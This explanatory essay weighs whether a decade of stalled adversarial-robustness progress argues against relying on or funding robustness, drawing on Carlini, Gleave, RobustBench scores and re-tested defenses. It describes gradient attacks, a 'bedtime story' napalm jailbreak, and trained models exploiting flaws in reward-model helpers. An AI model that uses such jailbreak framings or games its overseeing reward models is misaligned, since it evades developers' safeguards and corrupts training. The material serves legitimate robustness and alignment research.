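# Stalled progress in adversarial robustness as an argument against relying on it or investing in it

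## The argument from stalled progress

Adversarial robustness is how well a machine-learning model keeps behaving correctly when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail. Researchers have studied it intensively since 2013, when *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (Szegedy et al.) reported that changes too small to see could make an image classifier give almost any wrong answer. More than a decade of work has reduced this weakness but not removed it, even for small images. Some AI safety researchers conclude that plans for aligning advanced AI (getting it to do what the people responsible for it intend) should not depend on models that withstand attack. A stronger conclusion is that robustness research itself is a poor use of effort.

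### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered or chosen on purpose so that a model gets it wrong. Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, used a stock illustration in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* (2024), a talk to alignment researchers. He showed them a photograph that a good classifier labels "tabby cat" with 88% confidence, then a second picture that looks the same to any person but that the classifier labels "guacamole" with 99% confidence. Carlini readily admitted that mistaking a cat for guacamole won't hurt anyone, but the same weakness appears in models that do more important jobs.

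Making such a picture takes no special cunning. To train a classifier, an engineer measures how wrong its answers are (the loss), works out which way to nudge each of the model's internal numbers so that the loss falls, and repeats. This procedure is gradient descent. An attacker does nearly the same thing, but leaves the model alone and nudges the pixels so that the loss rises. Write f for the model, θ for its internal numbers, x for the picture, y for the correct label, L for the loss and δ for the change to the picture. Training looks for the θ that makes L(f_θ(x), y) small. The attack holds θ fixed and looks for the δ that solves

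maximize L(f_θ(x + δ), y), with no entry of δ larger than ε in size,

where ε caps how far any one pixel may move.

That cap is part of the threat model, the stated assumptions about what an attacker knows, may change and wants. In the most studied version, the attacker can inspect the whole model, may alter every pixel slightly, and wants any wrong label. Researchers usually test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with ε set at 8/255, so no pixel value moves by more than 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. They report clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test pictures that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share it still gets right under the strongest attack anyone has tried within the threat model. Reported robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, because a better attack could lower it.

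The most direct defense is adversarial training, in which developers attack their own model while they train it. Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, described the simplest recipe in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?* (2024). The developer attacks the model, adds the attacked inputs to the training data, trains on a mix of those and ordinary data, and repeats the process. Without the ordinary data, the model would lose its ability to do its original task. In the symbols above, the developer wants the θ that minimizes the attacker's maximum.

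Language models have a version of this problem called jailbreaking, in which a user's input gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. In an example Carlini gave, a model refuses a request for a napalm recipe but provides it when the user says their mother used to read them the recipe at bedtime. The model's behavior looks fine on typical inputs (the average case) but not on the most damaging input an attacker can find (the worst case). This gap made Carlini's expertise in fooling image classifiers relevant to people who work on alignment.

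### Carlini's warning

Carlini introduced himself as "the ghost of Christmas yet to come". He argues that if robustness was going to be easy anywhere, it should have been easy in his own field, where conditions were favorable. Training a model and attacking it both use gradient descent, so anyone who can train a model can also check a defense. Nobody can run gradient descent on a compiled C++ program to find its bugs, so people have to look for them one at a time. Image classifiers also have a simple goal, which is to give the altered picture the same label as the original.

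Yet researchers kept publishing defenses that didn't work. Carlini demonstrated this with a defense published that year at a conference he considers the best in computer security. The model scored 92% on clean CIFAR-10 images. When he ran the defenders' own attack code on a subset of them, accuracy rose to 100%, a sign that the attack was broken. He changed one character in the code to reverse the direction in which the attack followed the gradient, and accuracy fell to 5%.

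Carlini acknowledged that one embarrassing paper proves little about a field, so he turned to the best work. Record robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose in a roughly straight line until 2020, then flattened. Had the earlier trend continued, it would have reached about 90% by the time of the talk. He concluded that over nine thousand papers in ten years had brought very limited progress on "this one small problem".

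Carlini then argued that alignment researchers face a harder problem. Nobody knows how to write down a function that equals 1 whenever a model gives bomb-making instructions and 0 otherwise. An automatic search also needs a score that changes smoothly, to show whether each attempt is getting closer. The usual workaround is to measure how likely the model is to open its reply with "Sure, here is how to build a bomb", which can miss every other way of getting the same instructions out of it. Text also comes in separate chunks, which an attacker can swap but can't adjust slightly, as they could a pixel. Carlini thought the main consequence was that defenses are harder to check. He could tell in two days whether an image defense worked, and he didn't think anyone in the world could do that for a language model.

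Gleave, in the audience, asked whether text might still turn out easier to defend than images. Carlini agreed that it might. An image classifier takes about a million continuous values as input, while a prompt is perhaps a thousand words drawn from a hundred thousand possible tokens (the chunks of text a model reads), so an attacker has far fewer options with text. However, a working defense offers little reassurance if nobody can verify that it works.

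He advised choosing an alignment problem that is not a "strict superset" of the adversarial-example problem, since a superset can't be solved without also solving adversarial examples. He also argued that people who worry more about accidents than attackers should care about adversarial robustness, because a model that a determined adversary can't get to deceive its user won't do so by chance either.

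An adversary's success in making a system fail does not show that the system would fail if nobody were looking for the failure. For example, ordinary photographs are very unlikely to contain the exact pattern of noise that makes an image classifier label a cat as guacamole. So the record on adversarial examples threatens an alignment plan only if something in the plan searches for failures as an attacker would.

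### Gleave's agenda

In FAR.AI's research agenda, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), Gleave argued that training can exploit a model's weak spots without any malicious person being involved. Most proposals for aligning a powerful model use a helper model to train, score or check it. The typical helper is a reward model, which learns from human ratings to predict how much a person would approve of an answer. Developers then train the main model to earn high scores from the reward model, and this training also reinforces answers that the reward model scores highly by mistake. Gleave argued that even a fairly simple training procedure can find a helper's weak spots, and that a main model that has learned to exploit them will be misaligned. Some alignment methods expose their helpers to more of this pressure than others, but he found at least some risk in each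 one he rated.

He also argued that people working on safety had been too relaxed, often assuming that models would become robust on their own as they grew more capable. Gleave and his colleagues had just beaten a superhuman Go program by training an opponent specifically against it, a result that is hard to reconcile with that assumption. He put the chance of a solution before transformative AI (AI that changes the world on a very large scale) at one in five.

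If helpers will have exploitable flaws, developers can either make models more robust or use fault-tolerant alignment, which means methods designed to work even when some of the models involved can be exploited. Gleave compared this to the choice in computer security between patching the holes in a program and limiting the damage it can do once someone gets in. A fault-tolerant plan might stop the main model from querying the tools that will later test it. It might also use several very different helpers, so that a single helper that isn't fooled can flag the problem.

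Gleave compared adversarial robustness and fault-tolerant alignment on neglectedness (how little effort a problem already receives) and tractability (how much it yields to extra effort). He rated adversarial robustness low on neglectedness and low to medium on tractability. He called fault-tolerant alignment "highly neglected and plausibly tractable", though he said the idea needed more work. It was the approach that excited him most.

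### The argument in steps

Put Carlini's talk and Gleave's agenda together, push them a little further than either man does, and the argument looks like this:

1. Researchers spent a decade and thousands of papers on a version of robustness with a clear goal and an automatic check.
2. They made very limited progress.
3. So advanced AI systems will probably have exploitable weaknesses too, at least at the time when people first need to align them.
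4. Many alignment plans work only if some model in them holds up under a search for its mistakes. These plans contain the adversarial-example problem, often in a harder form.
5. So alignment plans should not depend on robust models.
6. An extra researcher does the most good on a problem that is neglected and tractable, and the past decade suggests that robustness is neither.
7. So robustness research is a poor investment.

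Whether to rely on adversarial robustness and whether to invest in it are separate questions, though people often treat them as one. Reliance depends on how likely robustness is to become good enough, soon enough, for a plan that fails without it, while investment depends on how much each extra year of work improves things. It is common for a defense to be too weak to rely on and still improve at a decent rate with more work. A bank that expects some of its staff to fall for phishing emails will limit what any one account can do, but it will still pay for phishing training, because reducing successful attacks is worthwhile even if the number never reaches zero.

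Conversely, someone who thinks models will become robust as they improve, without dedicated research, could rely on robustness and still think funding it is a waste.

Some robustness work remains even if developers accept the advice not to depend on robustness. Gleave points out that limiting the privileges of most components still leaves a small core that has to be trustworthy, though that core should be easier to secure than a whole system. There are also reasons to want robust models that are unrelated to helpers. AI Safety Book's *Robustness*, a textbook chapter, calls for progress so that people can't misuse or steal powerful systems. *Arguments for Robustness in AI Alignment*, an online essay, lists jailbreaks that let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, though it concedes that nobody has an approach that treats the cause at scale. These considerations bear on the importance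 of robustness, which people normally weigh alongside neglectedness and tractability. A difficult problem that many people already work on can therefore still deserve more work if enough depends on it.

Neither Carlini nor Gleave endorses the last step. Carlini had just spent two months with three colleagues breaking thirteen published defenses, yet he still wrote in *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), "I believe in this research direction." He objected to how people were pursuing it. Reviewers favored papers that claimed robustness under every threat model, which in his experience were wrong, and he wanted them to accept modest results under narrower assumptions. He was gloomier in the 2024 talk, where he told alignment researchers that if they repeated his field's mistakes they would have "nothing to show for it" in ten years. That is about as close as he comes to calling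 the work a bad investment, but he was advising alignment researchers on which problem to pick and didn't tell anyone to stop working on robustness.

In 2023 Gleave said that robustness was a fairly crowded area where people should "be selective". He named directions he thought underexplored: attacks that aren't limited to tiny changes, systems that resemble future AI more than a picture classifier does, and training that aims only to rule out catastrophic outcomes. By October 2024 he was more in favor of investing in robustness, but no more willing to rely on it. After running experiments on language models, he called adversarial training "pretty tractable" and wanted developers to try it with far more computing power than a nonprofit can afford. In the same talk he said that attackers still had a large advantage, and that adversarial training would have to become orders of magnitude more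 efficient to be a viable defense.

### Three explanations of the stall

The weakest step in the argument is inferring that progress will remain slow because it has been slow so far. Whether this inference holds depends on why progress stalled, and there are at least three possible explanations.

The problem may be intractable, perhaps because something about learning from data makes robust models impossible or too expensive to build. In the 2023 agenda, Gleave makes the milder argument that advances in machine learning help attackers and defenders alike, so the balance between them may never shift. One objection is that humans already solve the task, since, as Carlini says, any five-year-old can tell a cat from guacamole. Gleave finds this less reassuring. Humans may have adversarial examples that nobody has found, because nobody can run gradient descent on a brain, and cults do persuade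 people to give up their savings and sometimes their lives.

Researchers may also have posed the wrong problem. Carlini raised this possibility when he said of an attacker with full access to the model, "Maybe this is too hard of a problem." Two years earlier, his slides *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (2022) had separated three aims: robustness in general, robustness against the worst possible attack, and robustness against practical attacks. A field could stall on worst-case attacks and still make progress against practical ones. In the abstract of an early 2024 lecture, *Making Adversarial ML Practical*, he wrote that a decade of research had had "little practical impact" and that the largest models of the day did not use adversarial training against adversarial examples. Schneier on Security's *Attacking Machine Learning Systems* (2023) argues that the mathematical attacks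 make for good papers, but that most real attackers will probably exploit insecure software instead.

This explanation may not be good news, because a field that corrected its threat model could face a worse problem than the one it gave up. The standard test gives the attacker too much by granting full access to the model, but it is also too restrictive because it allows only changes that a person would hardly notice. Gleave regards attacks without that restriction as more realistic and much harder to defend against.

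Another possible explanation is that researchers have tried too few different things, since the nine thousand papers are not all independent attempts. In 2020 Carlini was troubled that the thirteen defenses had failed in basically the same way as earlier ones. They made gradients hard to follow, so a standard attack failed to find adversarial examples that still existed. He was most worried that the papers argued at length that this wasn't happening, when it was happening in every case. Most of the thirteen teams had tried an adaptive attack (one designed for the particular defense being tested), but not a strong enough one. Carlini blamed much of this on incentives. Someone who has spent six months building a defense gains nothing by breaking it, because a negative result won't get published. The big conferences were also receiving between fifty and a hundred defenses each, and had too few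 reviewers who could check them.

If that is what happened, the paper count badly overstates how much of the space anyone has searched. A good reply is that a field may have few surviving methods because attackers broke all the others, which is how an intractable problem would look to the people working on it.

The three explanations do make different predictions:

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
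|---|---|---|
| The problem is intractable | Theorems that rule out robustness under realistic conditions; robust accuracy that levels off however much computing power and data go in; new kinds of defense that fall once attackers adapt | Steady gains with more resources, or a defense that survives years of serious attack |
| Researchers posed the wrong problem | Flat scores on the standard test alongside real gains against attackers with limited access or limited aims; real attackers who rarely bother with tiny pixel changes | Safeguards on deployed systems that outsiders break as easily as researchers break benchmark defenses |
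| Researchers tried too few methods | Defenses that share a recipe and fail in the same way; jumps in performance when someone tries something different | Many unlike methods, each facing strong adaptive attacks, all stuck at about the same level |

More than one of these explanations could be partly true, but only intractability gives much support to the claim that robustness research is a poor investment. If the threat model was wrong, the sensible response is to fund work on better threat models, and if the methods were too alike, it is to fund more unusual ones. The advice not to depend on robust models has much stronger support, since none of the three explanations implies that robust models will arrive by any particular date. A mistaken threat model could weaken that advice for a chatbot whose attackers are members of the public who can't see its internals. It would weaken the advice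 less for a reward model, where the "attacker" is a training process that can try many answers and get a score for each.

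## Benchmark scores and re-tested defenses for image models

Carlini's claim that progress flattened after 2020 is about the best robust accuracy on the standard CIFAR-10 test. Checking it requires scores that are comparable from year to year, and for a long time there weren't any. Each team tested its own defense with its own attack, so a team with a weak attack could report a high score in good faith. In late 2020, the researchers who run RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image models, counted more than 2,000 papers on the topic and wrote that it was still unclear which approaches really worked.

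### AutoAttack

RobustBench scores every model with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four automated attacks. Their main ingredient is projected gradient descent (PGD), which carries out the gradient attack on an image in many small steps. The attacker starts from the original picture x and repeats one update:

x_next = clip(x_now + α · sign(∇L(x_now, y)))

Here ∇L is the gradient, which gives the direction to move each pixel to raise the loss. The attacker moves every pixel a small distance α in that direction. The clip step then compares each pixel with the original picture and pulls it back if it has moved by more than ε. If the attacker compares it with the previous step's picture instead, the total change can exceed ε.

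Running PGD requires choosing the step size, the number of steps and the loss, and poor choices produce a weak attack. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein built AutoAttack in 2020 to remove those choices. Two of its four attacks are forms of PGD that set their own step size. Each uses a different loss, because one of the losses can leave almost no gradient to follow when the model is very confident. The third attack looks for the smallest change to a picture that makes the model change its label. The fourth, called Square, uses no gradients. It alters square patches at random and keeps the changes that make the model do worse. A model counts as robust on a picture only if all four attacks fail.

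Croce and Hein then ran AutoAttack on more than 50 defended models. According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a survey of how researchers test robustness, robust accuracy was lower than originally reported in all but one case, often by more than 10 percentage points. Talluri attributes the inflated scores to badly tuned attacks and to gradients that were hard to follow.

An adaptive attack by a skilled person is a better test than AutoAttack. RobustBench's organizers agree, but they point out that such attacks take a lot of time and nobody can standardize them. So they run AutoAttack on every model they accept, exclude some kinds of model on which it tends to be unreliable, such as those with zero gradients, and lower a model's score when somebody finds a better attack.

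This last rule has already prevented one false record. A 2024 copy of the CIFAR-10 table, on a page of Carlini's website called *Initial Query*, includes a 2021 defense that added a component based on differential equations to an already robust model. It scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, higher than any other model in the table. But when testers also tried adversarial examples made against the original model, accuracy fell to 64.20%. The original model scores 66.56%, so the addition, which had seemed to raise accuracy by almost five points, had apparently lowered it. Another defense in the table, k-Winners-Take-All, dropped from 18.50% to 7.40% when testers restarted two of AutoAttack's own attacks more often.

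AutoAttack's scores, like any reported robust accuracy, are upper bounds on true robust accuracy. Talluri mentions a newer attack that beats AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models. But the scores for every year at least come from the same attacks.

### Scores from 2018 to 2024

The series starts with *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2018), in which Aleksander Madry and colleagues set out the form of adversarial training that most later work builds on. The table gives the best new model of each year. The figures up to 2023 and the whole right-hand column come from *Initial Query*. The 2024 record comes from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), which compares robust models with ordinary ones.

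| Year | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model | Best robust accuracy without added training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 44.04% | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | 59.53% | 89.69% | 53.08% |
| 2020 | 65.87% | 91.10% | 57.14% |
| 2021 | 66.56% | 92.23% | 57.71% |
| 2022 | 65.79% | 91.58% | 58.04% |
| 2023 | 71.07% | 93.27% | 57.09% |
| 2024 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 58.09% |

"Added" images here means both images from outside CIFAR-10 and images made by an image generator. RobustBench doesn't count generated images in its extra-data column, so it lists a model trained on 50 million of them as using no extra data.

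The table has no rows for 2025 and 2026 because, as of July 2026, Bunzel found no model on RobustBench newer than 2024. Perhaps nobody has beaten 75.28%, or perhaps few people still submit models, and the leaderboard alone doesn't show which.

Most of the improvement since 2018 came from training on more images. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training* (2020) offers a fairly clean comparison because the same team trained the same network design, WideResNet-70-16, with and without extra images. (The numbers give its depth in layers and its width as a multiple of a basic design.) The network scored 65.87% with the extra images and 57.14% without, a difference of 8.7 points. Network size mattered less in that comparison, since a much smaller network, WideResNet-28-10, still scored 62.76% with extra images.

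Generated images worked about as well as real ones as training data. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used 100 million of them and reached 66.10% with a WideResNet-70-16. Smaller networks scored lower with the same data, at 63.38% for a WideResNet-28-10 and 58.50% for an 18-layer network, so large models and large datasets seem to be needed together. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) reached 70.69% with the large network and half as many generated images. The better image generator probably explains most of that gain, though the training methods may have differed in other ways.

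New network designs and methods have added less. *Robust Principles* (2023) changed the network's layout, also trained it on 50 million generated images, and scored 0.4 points higher than *Better Diffusion Models*. Amini and colleagues set the 2024 record by applying a method called MeanSparse to a still larger network after training.

RobustBench has a shorter record for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in a thousand classes, with 30 robust models from 2019 to 2024. Attacks may change each pixel by at most 4/255, half the limit for CIFAR-10. The best model, also from Amini and colleagues, has 62.12% robust accuracy, and the average is 46.69%. Robust models have also become much better at classifying ordinary photographs. In Bunzel's yearly figures, the average clean accuracy of new robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56% in 2019 to 72.64% in 2022 and 77.35% in 2024. On CIFAR-100,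 which has a hundred classes of pictures the same size as CIFAR-10's, the best robust accuracy is still only 44.78%.

### Slowed or stopped

Percentage points are a slightly unfair way to measure a slowdown, because a model at 75% has less room to improve than a model at 44%. Log-odds adjust for this. If p is the robust accuracy, the odds are p/(1 − p), the number of attacked pictures the model gets right for each one it gets wrong. The best model's odds were 0.79 in 2018, 1.93 in 2020 and 3.05 in 2024. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so a given increase in log-odds multiplies the odds by the same factor wherever the model starts.

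These are the average yearly gains in the record, counting 66.56% as the record for both 2021 and 2022:

| Period | Percentage points per year | Log-odds per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 to 2020 | 10.9 | 0.45 |
| 2020 to 2022 | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| 2022 to 2024 | 4.4 | 0.21 |
| 2020 to 2024 as a whole | 2.4 | 0.11 |

Progress after 2020 was more than four times slower in percentage points and about four times slower in log-odds, so scores approaching 100% don't explain the slowdown. Carlini's extrapolation is also more plausible in log-odds. A straight line in percentage points through the 2018 and 2020 scores would pass 100% by 2024, which is impossible, but a straight line in log-odds reaches 92%. That is close to the 90% he gave in his talk, though the actual record was 75%.

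The record plateaued only from 2020 to 2022, when it rose by 0.7 points. It rose by 8.7 points over the next two years, which is a little under half the original pace in log-odds.

The early pace of progress was probably unsustainable. Researchers gained 21.8 points between 2018 and 2020, but 15.5 of those came in 2019, when a model trained on extra images first took the record, a change that could happen only once. The highest attainable score may also be nearer 90% than 100%, if some attacked pictures no longer clearly show their original subject. Both points make the later slowdown look somewhat less damning.

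Methods that use no added images have improved much less. Their best robust accuracy rose from 57.14% in 2020 to 58.09% in 2024, and "plateau" is accurate here. Part of the reason may be that researchers lost interest in competing without added images once they knew how much those images helped. But if someone had found a much better way to learn robustness from the original 50,000 training images, other teams would have had good reason to copy it, and it would probably have appeared in the table.

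### The price in clean accuracy

Robust models make more mistakes on ordinary pictures than ordinary models do. Robustness papers usually report a robust model's clean accuracy without an ordinary model's score for comparison, so a reader can't tell how much the defense lowered it. Bunzel calculated the difference for all 186 adversarially trained models that RobustBench listed across its four tests.

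On the standard CIFAR-10 test, the robust models average 87.49% clean accuracy, against 99.50% for the best ordinary model. That 12-point gap overstates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary model also has a stronger design. For a fairer comparison, Bunzel pairs each robust model with an ordinary model of the same design, or of a related design where nobody has published a figure for the same one. This shrinks the gap to 7.6 points. He used a related design for about half of the 186 models, but leaving those out hardly changes the gap on this test (7.9 points).

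| Test | Average gap to best ordinary model | Average gap to similar design | Most robust model: clean / robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 12.0 points | 7.6 points | 93.6% / 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 29.5 points | 17.5 points | 75.13% / 44.78% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 17.9 points | 8.5 points | 78.80% / 62.12% |

Robust models now lose less clean accuracy than they used to. Madry's model had 87.14% clean accuracy, and the 2024 record holder has 93.6% along with far better robustness, so researchers haven't simply been trading one kind of accuracy for the other. Some have recovered part of the lost clean accuracy by combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one. According to *Initial Query*, MixedNUTS, a 2024 model of this kind, has 95.19% clean accuracy and 69.71% robust accuracy.

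The remaining loss of accuracy on ordinary pictures is still a lot for a company to accept if it rarely faces attackers. A model with 93.6% accuracy makes 6.4 errors per hundred ordinary pictures, about 13 times as many as the best ordinary model. This may help explain why, as Carlini observed, the largest models of the day were not adversarially trained. The robust accuracy record does not measure this loss, so it could rise steadily even if nobody used the models.

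### Defenses that failed a second test

The leaderboard lists defenses that have held up, but those that failed matter just as much to the argument from stalled progress. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Carlini and David Wagner broke seven defenses from that year's ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Talluri credits them with showing that obfuscated or "masked" gradients, which hide adversarial examples from PGD without removing them, were a systematic cause of failure.

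The obvious remedy was for defenders to design their own adaptive attacks, and many began to, but defenses still failed. Carlini, Florian Tramèr and two colleagues broke thirteen of them in 2020, and a 2024 defense's score fell from 92% to 5% after Carlini made a one-character correction.

Defenses that rely on randomness have been especially hard to test. One popular defense, diffusion purification, uses an image generator to clean each picture before it reaches the classifier. Talluri describes a 2025 re-test by Kassis and colleagues, who found that earlier evaluations had used incorrect gradients through the generator and too few random runs. With both mistakes fixed, the defense's robustness collapsed, even when it took a majority vote over several runs. Another group independently confirmed the result.

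People who re-test defenses tend to pick the ones they expect to break, so the tallies from 2018 and 2020 don't show the failure rate for the whole field. Croce and Hein's collection of more than 50 models is better for estimating that rate, and it supports the view that inflated scores were normal.

But the inflation was very uneven. For the 2020 record model, the team reported 65.87% and AutoAttack measured 65.88%. For the same team's smaller model, in second place, the figures were 62.76% and 62.80%. The team had trained both models adversarially and attacked them at least as hard as the standard test does. Four defenses at the bottom of the same RobustBench table scored between 0% and 1.35%, no better than having no defense, and two of them had appeared at leading conferences. Adversarial training can have this problem too. Talluri cites work that found masked gradients in TRADES, a well-known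 variant, under certain settings. Still, its scores have generally survived re-testing, while those of other empirical defenses generally haven't.

### Fort's ensemble

In August 2024, *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) seemed to offer a good alternative to adversarial training. It described a defense that reached about 72% on CIFAR-10 without any adversarial training and about 78% with a little of it. The record at the time was 73.71%. In an online post announcing the work, *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment* (2024), Fort said the defense had matched or beaten the best robustness with 100 to 1,000 times less computing power.

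Fort quoted Carlini's remark about nine thousand papers and took it as a reason to work harder on adversarial robustness, although the stall is usually cited as a reason not to rely on it or invest in it. He thought adversarial examples in vision were a much easier problem with the same structure as AI alignment, so researchers would have to solve them on the way to aligning AI. He dismissed adversarial training as brute force that patches mistakes one at a time, and he looked to human vision for a better approach.

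The defense has three parts. The first copies each picture at four resolutions, from 32 pixels across down to 4, and adds noise, small shifts and changes of contrast and color to the copies. The network processes all the copies at once, somewhat as a person sees an object through constant small eye movements. The second part predicts the label from many layers inside the network instead of only the last one. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had noticed that when an attack makes the final layer classify a picture of a dog as a car, most of the earlier layers still classify it as a dog.

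The last part, CrossMax, combines the scores that each layer gives every label. It first subtracts each layer's highest score from all of that layer's scores, so that no layer can dominate through extreme confidence. It then subtracts, for each label, the highest score any layer gave it, so that a label can't win because of one outlying layer. Finally, it uses the third-highest of the layers' scores for each label, so an attacker who completely fools a single layer should gain almost nothing.

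There were good reasons to take this seriously. The model did well against AutoAttack, including the version designed for models with random components. When the researchers attacked it with no limit on how much the image could change, the altered images looked to people like the attacker's chosen class. This also happens with adversarially trained models, and it suggested that the gradients were meaningful. The researchers also tested variations of CrossMax and concluded that it was very unlikely to be masking gradients by accident.

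The 78% figure came from 128 test pictures, a weakness that was visible from the start. With a sample that small, the standard error is about 3.7 points, so the 4.4-point lead over the record could easily have been luck, even if the attack had been perfect.

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, including Carlini and Tramèr, re-tested the defense in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024). They first ran two existing checks for masked gradients. In one, they plotted the loss around a picture and found a surface so spiky that PGD was unlikely to find an adversarial example. In the other, they altered the model so that every picture was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby, then ran the original attack on it. A sound attack should find all of these examples, but this one found 60%.

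Their own attack got around this obstacle. They trained the defense with its public code and measured 61.8% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. Plain PGD with 500 steps lowered this to 54.0%. They then replaced CrossMax with a simple average, attacked that easier model, and tested the resulting images on the real defense, which classified only 32.6% correctly. Averaging the gradient over many random runs, a standard technique against randomized defenses, lowered the figure to 27.5%. Finally, they took a few more PGD steps on the real defense, restarting this stage several times, and reported a final accuracy of 4% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100.

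*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) then showed that each new round of the attack had measured the 8/255 limit from the previous round's altered picture rather than from the original. The changes added up to nearly 16/255 after two rounds and about 24/255 after three, and with 20 rounds they could reach 160/255, enough to obscure the picture with noise. Tramèr publicly called the bug "an unfortunate mistake". Within a few months, defenders had made a weak defense look strong by using a broken attack, and some of the field's most experienced attackers had made the same kind of error in the other direction, with a broken attack that made a weak defense look even weaker than it was.

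Zhang and colleagues corrected the code and published new figures of 11% on CIFAR-10 (down from 62% under AutoAttack) and 14% on CIFAR-100 (down from 48%). Fort tested a stronger version of the model himself and reported a preliminary figure of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. He rightly called this robustness "non-trivial", but the best adversarially trained model on CIFAR-100 already had 42.67% when he announced the defense. On CIFAR-10, the corrected 11% is about the same as random guessing, while Madry's model from 2018 keeps 44%. The re-test used only 100 images, but a fall from 62% to 11% is far too large to be sampling noise.

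Fort and Lakshminarayanan hadn't released their largest models or the adversarially trained version, so Zhang and colleagues could test neither, and nobody has strictly refuted the 78% score. It would still be strange to believe it, given how the public version fared and how much the score depended on an attack that missed adversarial examples it should have found. The claim about computing power fails for the same reason, since needing little computing power is only an advantage if the defense provides the robustness.

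Fort also objected to the test itself. He showed a lecture audience two pictures that had fooled his model within the 8/255 limit, and most people agreed with the model's "mistakes" when they had to choose from a short list of classes. This is limited evidence because he used only two pictures and restricted the audience's choices.

### The survivors and the cause of the stall

Zhang and colleagues count adversarial training, certification and randomized smoothing as the three approaches to robustness that have lasted. Certification calculates a guaranteed minimum for a model's robustness and trains the model to raise it. In randomized smoothing, the developer trains a model on noisy pictures and then combines its answers to perhaps a thousand noisy copies of each new picture, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability. Guarantees can lower a model's accuracy on ordinary pictures.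 One certified model in *Initial Query* has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and gets fewer than half of ordinary pictures right. All three approaches date from before 2020. Fort's ensemble would have been a fourth lasting approach.

If progress has stalled because researchers have tried too few things, an unusual approach should occasionally bring a jump in performance. Fort's ensemble seemed to bring one, but the gain disappeared under attack. This is only weak evidence against that explanation because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, most of the ensemble's ingredients were old ideas that had already failed on their own. They also note that researchers had tried adversarial training and wrongly dismissed it before someone made it work, so a list of broken defenses is a poor guide to which ideas can't work.

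The number of broken defenses is also weaker evidence that the problem is intractable than it may seem. Zhang and colleagues used only existing techniques, and they think attackers now rarely need a new idea to break a defense, only patience and care. If so, many defenses failed because their makers stopped attacking them too early, when they could have found the flaws before publishing and spent the time on something else. These failures are a good reason to distrust the next impressive claim and not to build an alignment plan on one, but they are weaker evidence about whether a careful team would find a robust method if it kept looking.

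The verified scores are also ambiguous, because the leaderboard alone doesn't show why progress has stalled. By 2022, scores had been flat for two years. The next year's record came from the same basic method, adversarial training, with more and better training images. The stall was therefore at least partly due to a shortage of good training data.

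## What theorems say about whether robustness is possible

A proof that robust models can't exist would be the best possible support for the intractability explanation, because developers couldn't overcome that limit the way they can make up for a shortage of training images. Researchers have proved several kinds of limits, and how much each one matters for real systems depends on its assumptions.

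*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why attackers can fool every known classifier: no robust classifier exists; one exists but takes too much training data to find; there is enough data, but the computation would take impossibly long; or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. The last reason would fit the explanation that researchers have tried too few methods. The other three would make the problem intractable, though people can sometimes get more data.

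### Distances in high dimensions

A picture with d pixel values is a point in d-dimensional space, and distances behave strangely when d is large. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) studied this with an invented task. The model is given a random point from one of two spheres with the same center, of radius 1 and 1.3, and has to tell which sphere it is on.

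They proved that if a model gets a share q of the inner sphere right, the average distance from a random point on that sphere to the nearest mistake is at most about

Φ⁻¹(q) / √d

Here Φ⁻¹(q) is defined so that a share q of a bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(q) standard deviations above the mean. For 99% accuracy it is 2.33. In 500 dimensions, the nearest mistake is then at most about 0.10 away on average, while two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart. Cutting the error rate from one in a hundred to one in ten million raises that limit only to about 0.23.

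To see why, suppose someone could arrange the mistakes to be as far as possible from all other points. The best arrangement is a cap around one pole. But nearly all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, so even a cap with 1% of the surface reaches almost to the equator, and most points are close to the cap.

The theorem applies only to a model that makes some mistakes. Gilmer and colleagues trained a standard network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million test points, yet an attack found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18. Given unlimited data, a network that squares its inputs, which suits this task, learned to separate the spheres perfectly and had no adversarial examples. Bubeck and colleagues point out that a programmer could solve the task by measuring each point's distance from the center. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust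 Features* (2018) describes another method that produces a near-perfect robust classifier from a modest amount of data.

Real pictures also aren't spread evenly over a sphere. For MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of mistakes that covers 1% of pictures and is, on average, 6.59 away from a picture. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had mistakes only 1.3 away, so it could become much more robust without becoming more accurate.

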